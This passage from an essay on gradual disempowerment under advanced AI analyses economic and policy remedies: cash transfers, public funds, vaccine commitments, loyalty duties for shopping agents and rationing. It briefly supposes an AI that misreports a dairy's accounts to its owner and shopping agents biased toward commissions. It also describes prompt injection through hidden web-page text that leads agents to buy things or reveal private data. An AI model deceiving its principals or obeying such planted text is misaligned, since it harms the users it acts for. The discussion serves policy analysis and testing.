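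Land would not become abundant, and as the earlier rent example showed, people whose incomes fall behind everyone else's can afford less of it. Duvenaud therefore expects a long, comfortable period before the dangerous one, which would come once the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce.

He thinks that ordinary property taxes could then force people out of their homes. Suppose a family has an income of $60,000 and pays a 1% tax on a home worth $400,000. If the home's value rises by 10% a year and the family's income by 2%, the tax exceeds their whole income after about 36 years. The family wouldn't be poor, since their home would be worth over $12 million, but they would have to sell it. If land had become that expensive everywhere, the money might not buy them much land elsewhere.

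Wiblin objects that people would surely have reserved part of the Earth for themselves by then, and that the rest of the solar system has far more resources. Duvenaud asks who could make such a promise. A city government can protect a forest for its monkeys, but without a government, each new household on the edge of the forest has a reason to clear a little more. The disagreement is then about politics, since a market can't set land aside for people whom others can outbid.

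### Can obedient AI protect its owner?

The aristocrats had to rely on stewards and managers with interests of their own, which owners of well-behaved AI might not have to do. One reader of the LessWrong essay imagines an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had the same share of all industrialists and workers, all devoted to making the aristocrats richer. These aristocrats would have known about the new factories as soon as anyone else and would probably have kept their share.

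Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons it may fail. First, governments and companies might keep the most capable and loyal systems for themselves and give everybody else a limited version, especially if a loyal system could help its user organize against those in power. Second, an agent that gives its owner perfect advice can't make other owners cooperate.

The second problem can arise even when agents are perfectly obedient. Suppose two investors with such agents each own machines worth $1 million, which earn 10% a year. One spends 40% of the profit and reinvests the rest, while the other reinvests everything. After 50 years the first has about $18 million and the second about $117 million. The first investor has lived well and grown much richer, but their share of the combined wealth has fallen from half to 14%.

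If the second investor likes owning things, the economy is still following a human preference, even if it is an odd one. But the second investor could instead be a fund whose rules require it to reinvest forever, or a country that would rather spend the money on its people but reinvests because it fears a rival. In those cases, the machines still follow their instructions, but the growth may not be what anyone wants.

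### Taxes and votes

If employers no longer pay people, governments can do so through taxes. The tax wouldn't have to be high, because in an economy ten times the size of today's, 5% of all income would equal half of what people and firms earn now. *How to Count AIs* also relies on politics, since people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

The difficulty is whether governments would still want to help. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI models, recommends passing such taxes early, before governments get most of their revenue from AI and lose their reason to care about citizens. (It also asserts that most people in oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to square with Oman's record on child deaths.)

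Duvenaud fears that payments from the state would make politics more bitter. If a basic income is all that anyone has, the only way to get ahead is to campaign for a larger share. Today most people are too busy to block roads all day. A government facing millions of people with nothing else to do might restrict their right to protest, and it would no longer have to let them move around freely to get to work. Wiblin sees a tension in people losing power because they have more time and better tools for using it. Duvenaud agrees, and thinks the extra time and better tools would provoke the crackdown.

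Votes also depend on somebody to enforce the result. Today, someone who wants to seize power has to persuade thousands of soldiers, who may refuse. If the army were made of machines, controlling their passwords could be enough to seize power.

International competition seems a weaker objection to generous payments. Suppose two countries start with equal economies that earn 10% a year on their capital. One spends 5% of its income on its people and reinvests the rest, while the other reinvests everything. After 50 years, the second economy is only about a quarter larger. That difference could matter in a war, but it hardly forces a country to abandon its citizens. The pressure would be greater if keeping people comfortable also used land and energy that had become scarce.

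Norway's experience suggests that an established democracy can share wealth that its people did little to produce. But Norwegians still staff the ministries, the police and the army, so they could refuse to carry out orders.

### A few people's preferences, or no one's?

Both sides largely agree that people who live on wages could lose most of their influence over production, but they disagree about who would gain it. One critic of the paper expects shareholders or dictators to end up in charge, and asks how shareholders, taxpayers and corrupt politicians could all fail to get rich from an enormously productive economy. A coauthor has replied that the harm would come more from competition than from obviously bad decisions, because a chief executive can stop one company from doing something harmful but its rivals will carry on.

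The critic's position fits history better. When aristocrats lost their wealth or kings lost their power, other people gained it, and when shareholders lose control of a company, its managers usually take over. But until now, anyone able to run an estate or a company has been a person with their own wants, so we can't learn much from history about managers who might want nothing for themselves.

The second disagreement is over whether owners can direct what they don't understand. Someone who owns shares in a dairy may not know how to make cheese, but can see whether the dividend arrives and sell the shares if it doesn't. This gives owners a reasonable amount of control, and companies do generally enrich their shareholders. The coauthor thinks owners have less control than this suggests, because investors already know very little about what their companies do. A shareholder can't easily tell,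 for example, whether the dairy could have paid twice as much. If an AI system ran the dairy, supplied the accounts and advised the shareholder on how to read them, the shareholder would depend completely on its honesty.

Future evidence could help settle this. The Intelligence Curse proposes tracking where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. But mining provides about a third of revenue in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the world's poorest countries, so people can live very differently in countries with similar figures. What democracies do as taxes on wages shrink would be more informative. If they keep paying for schools and pensions, votes can probably keep governments serving people even when governments don't depend on taxing their wages.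 If they cut both while revenue from AI companies is rising, Kulveit and colleagues are more likely to be right.

How companies use their profits could help show whether a few owners control the economy or no one does. If owners are in control, they should be able to spend profits on yachts, charities or rockets whenever they choose. It would suggest they had lost control if companies kept reinvesting nearly everything after their owners had asked for cash, or if boards regularly found that they couldn't reverse an AI's decision without ruining the company. Heavy investment alone is consistent with either case, because owners who expect to be paid later would also reinvest now.

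Researchers could also compare what teams of people and AI produce with what people produce alone, to see whether the work reflects different values. Duvenaud's plans include a "Gradual Disempowerment Index" to track how much influence people are losing. The index would also have to record successful resistance, such as strikes and elections that changed how firms used AI, to account for Jedlička's objection. If strikes stopped working while elections still changed policy, people would have lost leverage as workers but not as citizens.

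## What could give more people's preferences weight?

People who lose leverage as workers could still influence what firms make if they had money that didn't come from a job. When a charity gave cash to poor households in rural Kenya, nearby businesses sold much more and barely raised their prices. But cash doesn't ensure that an AI shopping agent acts in its user's interest, and it may not be enough to get a company to develop a vaccine. Most remedies also need a government that answers to most of its citizens, though a few can work without one.

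### Cash for poor customers

Between 2014 and 2017 the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya. This was about three quarters of what such a household spent in a year. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, used the program as an experiment. They chose at random which of 653 villages would get the money, and in those villages every household with a thatched roof received it. In the busiest twelve months, the payments were equal to more than 15% of the yearly output of the villages that got them. (One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly.)

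Business revenue rose by 65% in the villages that got money and by 48% in those that didn't, because some of the money also reached businesses in nearby villages. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when the most money was arriving, so people were getting more goods. Households that received nothing also spent 13% more, mostly because they earned more in wages.

Each dollar from GiveDirectly raised local output by about $2.50, because people spent the same money again. Recipients spent about 76 cents of each dollar on things produced locally. If whoever earned those 76 cents also spent 76% of them locally, that would add another 58 cents. If this continued forever, the total would be about $3.20, somewhat more than the $2.50 Egger and colleagues measured.

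Egger and colleagues tentatively suggest that sellers could supply so much more without new equipment because many of them had been idle for much of the day. A miller who spends most of the day waiting for customers, for example, can grind more grain without buying a second mill. The typical shop or workshop had no staff besides its owner, and the average business outside farming had 1.9 customers an hour.

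But sellers did little to expand. Egger and colleagues found no sign that people opened new businesses, and existing ones invested little beyond keeping slightly more stock. So the transfers helped poor buyers get more of what was already on sale, but there is no evidence that anyone developed new products for them. This may be because GiveDirectly paid only once and told recipients so in advance. A miller who expects customers to run out of money next year has no reason to buy a second mill. A lasting income might attract new firms and products, as steadily growing demand did in Jaravel's American data, but the Kenyan experiment can't confirm that.

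The strongest objection to applying these results elsewhere is that the money came from donors outside the area. A government would have to tax people, who would then spend less, so total output would probably rise by much less than $2.50 per dollar. Production would still shift toward what the recipients wanted. Prices could also rise more where sellers have no spare capacity. In a city short of housing, for instance, landlords might end up with much of the money.

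### Stopping automation or sharing the gains

Governments could instead try to protect workers' wages by discouraging automation. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, uses a model to compare an economy in which firms automate freely with one in which they don't automate at all. "Incomplete markets" means that people can't buy insurance against their skills losing value. They can protect themselves only by saving, and their savings pay for the economy's equipment.

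The answer depends on what automation does. In an optimistic case, it makes the economy much more productive and leaves most existing equipment useful. In a pessimistic case, it raises productivity less, makes a lot of equipment obsolete and makes it harder for low-skilled workers to move into skilled jobs.

| Average consumption per household | Firms automate freely | No automation |
|---|---|---|
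| Optimistic case, everyone | 1.474 | 1.246 |
| Optimistic case, low-skilled households with few savings | 0.702 | 0.844 |
| Pessimistic case, everyone | 0.609 | 1.246 |

In the optimistic case, stopping automation raises the consumption of low-skilled households with few savings by 20% but lowers total consumption by 15%. Sharing the gains from automation would be better for both these households and the rest of the population. Low-skilled households with few savings make up 16% of the population and each loses 0.142 from automation, so compensating them would take about 0.023 per household across the whole population, a tenth of the average household's gain of 0.228. A real tax would reduce the gain somewhat, and low-skilled households with more savings may need help too, but there is plenty left to cover both.

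In the pessimistic case there are no gains to share, and stopping automation doubles total consumption. Much of this result comes from the assumption about skills. If automation instead made it easier for low-skilled workers to move up, consumption would be 1.162 with the same amount of automation, nearly as high as with no automation.

Bayraktar places the United States close to the boundary between the two cases, slightly on the pessimistic side. This is weak evidence, because Bayraktar assumes rather than measures how AI has changed workers' pay, and small changes to those assumptions reverse the result.

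A tax on automation, which the layoff model described earlier supports, can't both stop automation and pay for large transfers. In Bayraktar's pessimistic case, a tax of 0.589 per unit of automation stops it completely and so raises nothing. A tax of 0.20 cuts automation by almost half and pays each household 0.048, after administration uses up 15% of the revenue. If the government directs the money toward people with low earnings and few savings, the poorest low-skilled households get 0.112 each, which is more than twice as much but still small compared with what automation costs them.

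### Owning part of the capital

Taxes on wages bring in less as wages shrink. A public fund that owns shares and other capital would instead receive more as income moved from workers to owners.

If such a fund owned 30% of the capital in the earlier worked example, it could pay all hundred people the same dividend. Once the workers' wages had fallen to 30 and capital earned 70, the fund would collect 21 and pay 18.9 of it to the 90 workers. Spending on the basic good would then be about 49 instead of 38, enough to sustain the product that needed sales of 40. If wages disappeared, the workers would still receive 27 from the fund, and spending on the basic good would be 36 instead of 20. That would be too little to sustain the product, but firms would still have a reason to make other things for workers.

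Alaska has had a fund of this kind since 1976. The Alaska Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil income, and since 1982 it has paid an equal yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, to nearly every resident, including children. The dividend doesn't seem to make people stop working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no fall in employment, although more people worked part time.

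But the dividend is much too small to replace a wage. The fund holds roughly $110,000 per resident. If it paid out 5% a year and the state kept none, each person would get $5,500. Replacing a $40,000 wage at that rate would take $800,000 per person, about seven times what Alaska has. Few governments have oil to sell, so most would have to buy the capital with tax revenue or take shares in companies, and owners would resist.

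How the dividends are divided also matters. In Bayraktar's pessimistic case, raising domestic households' share of automation profits from zero to 60% increases total consumption by only 1.5%. Low-skilled households with few savings gain very little, because the model divides the profits in proportion to the capital households already own. An equal dividend like Alaska's would help them more.

Governments could also give people shares of their own, which politicians would find harder to take back. But people who need money may sell them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a few people ended up owning much of the country's industry. A rule against selling would prevent this, but it would also stop a family from using its shares in an emergency.

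### Paying for medicines before they exist

Even a generous dividend might not get anyone to develop a medicine for a disease of poor countries. In the earlier example, a drug company could earn $25 million a year from such a medicine, but the research was worthwhile only above $50 million. Donors could close the gap by adding a little more than $25 million a year, but they would have to commit in advance. Once a company has paid for its research and factory, buyers can press it to sell for little more than the cost of making another dose, and a company that expects this may never start the research.

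An *advance market commitment* is a promise of this kind. Donors agree to pay extra for a product that meets certain standards, and in return the company accepts a limit on its price. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine for rich countries already existed, and companies were in the late stages of testing vaccines that covered the strains common in poor countries.

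Under the terms described in *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), a company had to supply an agreed number of doses each year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. The donors expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised a share of those doses got the same share of the $1.5 billion, as a bonus on its first doses. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the total, which entitled each to $225 million on top of the price.

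Linking the bonus to capacity was important. If the donors had instead added a few dollars to every dose, a company with no competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, though more slowly.

By 2016 companies were supplying more than 160 million doses a year to 60 of the 73 eligible countries. By 2018 the vaccine reached nearly half the children it was meant for. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that it has saved 700,000 lives.

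This is strong evidence for the vaccine but weaker evidence for the commitment, because nobody knows when poor countries would have got the vaccine without it. Kremer and colleagues compare it with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. Gavi, the organization that ran the program, supported purchases of both over similar periods, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had a commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner. If it had grown as slowly as coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. Other differences between the two vaccines could explain the gap, and all three authors had helped design the program.

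Activists objected that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that companies also have to recover the cost of their factories, and may fear that richer countries will demand the same low price. The US government pays $137 a dose. They calculate that a price of $2 would have been a mistake if it carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

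Because the vaccines were nearly ready, the program mainly tested whether a commitment can get companies to build enough capacity. It provides little evidence on whether a commitment can get them to develop a medicine from scratch, which is what patients with the most neglected diseases need. Politics may also keep donors from trying this, because a company with a nearly finished product has more reason to lobby than a laboratory with an early idea, and politicians prefer results while they are still in office. Donors also choose which diseases to target, so patients' preferences count only as far as donors care about them.

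### A legal duty of loyalty for shopping agents

A lawyer may not secretly take money from the other side, but no equivalent rule clearly applies to the company behind a shopping agent. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that American law treats software as a tool of the person using it, so the software can't owe anyone a duty of loyalty. Courts are also unlikely to impose that duty on the company that makes the agent, because users don't control the company closely enough. Congress or a regulator would have to create the duty.

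One proposal is that companies providing AI agents should disclose payments from sellers, avoid steering users toward their own products or partners at the users' expense, and use the data they collect only for the task unless the user agrees to more. These rules would start with health care and finance, where similar duties already exist, so shoppers might have to wait for the same protections.

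The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would cover shopping directly. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee. According to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), agents would have to act in their users' best interests, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would keep a register of trusted agents. Large platforms would have to give access to the agents their users choose. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* reports that an earlier draft applied this rule to platforms with at least 50 million American customers.

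The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't specify when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays if an agent misunderstands an instruction. The bill also covers agents that enter a platform through a special interface, but not those that control the user's browser, as Perplexity's does. Opening platforms to outside agents also creates security risks. A dishonest seller can hide text in a web page that an agent mistakes for its user's instructions, causing it to buy something or reveal private information.

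The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without new legislation. Its guidelines require people who endorse products to disclose payments that might affect how much others trust the endorsement. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should apply to AI agents, but it is unclear whether the FTC will enforce them that way.

The European Commission also proposed new rules, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11, 2026. The act would ban websites and apps designed to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It also deals with AI agents that act for people, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it.

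The proposal seems to have gaps in how it covers agents. It would ban harmful personalized prices only if the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the buyer is a minor or vulnerable, so a seller could apparently still infer an ordinary adult's willingness to pay from how their agent shops and charge them more. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people well when they use agents. Among existing EU laws, the AI Act imposes transparency duties on agents, but whether the Digital Services Act covers them is uncertain, according to Hogan Lovells, another law firm.

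Disclosing that sellers pay an agent's provider would probably do little for shoppers on its own. Few people read such notices, and those who do still can't see which products the agent passed over. Lawsuits wouldn't help much either, because a user who loses two dollars on a lamp is unlikely to notice, let alone sue.

Independent testers could make better use of disclosed commissions than shoppers can. For example, a tester could ask an agent for a $30 lamp 400 times, offering the same two equally good lamps each time but varying which one carries the higher commission. An agent that ignored commissions would pick the higher-commission lamp about half the time, and chance would rarely move that share by more than five percentage points. If the agent picked it 60% of the time, the commission would almost certainly be the reason. But testers can do this only if they know what sellers pay,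 or if some sellers agree to vary their commissions.

The best objection to a strict duty of loyalty is that it could hurt people with little money. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the AI AGENT Act's limits on advertising and user data to push providers toward subscriptions and flat fees. As the earlier example showed, someone who spends $300 a month can be better off with a free but slightly biased agent than with a loyal one that costs $10. Charging sellers a flat fee per order, as described earlier, would keep the agent free.

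### When spending shouldn't decide

Most countries don't let people buy kidneys for transplant, because few of us think a richer patient should get one first. Selling ordinary goods at market prices can also leave them with people who don't need them much. In 1977 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that prices get a good to those who need it most when incomes are fairly equal and needs differ a lot. When incomes are very unequal and needs are similar, giving everyone the same ration can work better.

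Suppose a town has ten fans for sale during a heat wave and twenty households, ten of packers and ten of lawyers. Half of each group badly need a fan because an elderly parent lives with them. Packers would pay $40 if they need a fan and $10 if they don't, while lawyers would pay $120 or $30. At a price of $35, the fans go to the ten households that need them. Now suppose the lawyers are richer and would pay $200 or $50. The price rises above $40, the lawyers buy all ten fans, and only five go to households that need one. A lottery would also get five fans to households that need one, on average, and it would give packers the same chance as lawyers.

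Rationing has its own failures. If the town gave fans only to people who said they needed one, everybody would say they did. Britain rationed food during the Second World War and for nine years afterwards, which kept basic foods within reach of poor families but also created a black market. Low ration prices also give producers less reason to make more, whereas a high price for fans might bring in a truckload from the next town. A ban on selling kidneys keeps rich patients from outbidding poor ones, but it doesn't shorten the waiting list.

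Governments can also fund services directly. In the earlier nursery example, rising rents left a neighborhood with four nurseries instead of five. The city could keep all five open by paying each one 12,500 euros a year toward its rent, or 62,500 euros in total. But officials have to decide whether parents want a fifth nursery, and they may listen most to the parents who are best at complaining.

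Voting on such decisions gives rich and poor people the same formal weight. Its main weakness is that a vote can't show how much somebody cares. If most households in the neighborhood have no children and mildly prefer more parking, they can outvote parents who badly need a nursery. And Gilens and Page found that governments often do what richer people want anyway.

Some organizations have kept the advantages of prices without giving more weight to whoever has more money. Feeding America, a network of about 200 food banks, used to offer donated food to each of them in turn. Since 2005 it has given them an internal currency to bid with, and those that serve more poor people get more of it. A food bank with plenty of potatoes can now save its currency for cereal. This works partly because someone trustworthy decides how much currency each food bank gets. A government that used such a system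 for housing or medicine would have to make the same decision for millions of people, who would all have reasons to ask for more.

### Which remedies need a government that answers to its citizens?

Private donors paid for the transfers in Kenya and part of the vaccine commitment, so neither kind of help has to come from a responsive government. But donors choose whom to help and can stop giving. A consumer group could test shopping agents without the state's help, unless the law forbade it. The other remedies depend much more on the state.

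| Remedy | Who could provide it | What an unresponsive government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | Governments or charities | Stop its own payments |
| Dividends from a public fund | Governments | Keep the money for itself |
| Shares that people own | Governments at first, then the owners | Tax or seize them |
| Advance market commitments | Governments or donors | Leave the disease to donors |
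| Duty of loyalty for agents | Legislatures, regulators and courts | Not enforce it |
| Rationing and public services | Mostly governments | Favor its supporters |

Alaska's experience shows that a dividend can be vulnerable even in a democracy. In 2016, when low oil prices had left the state with a budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half. The state's highest court upheld the cut in 2017 because the legislature has to approve the money each year.

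Voters did respond in 2018, electing Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to restore full dividends. The legislature has still mostly paid less than the old formula would give, because it also needs the fund's money for schools and other services, and Alaskans don't want an income tax. Their votes have preserved the dividend but haven't determined its size. Citizens who had no other income would have a stronger reason to defend such a payment, but they would also have more to lose if their votes stopped counting.
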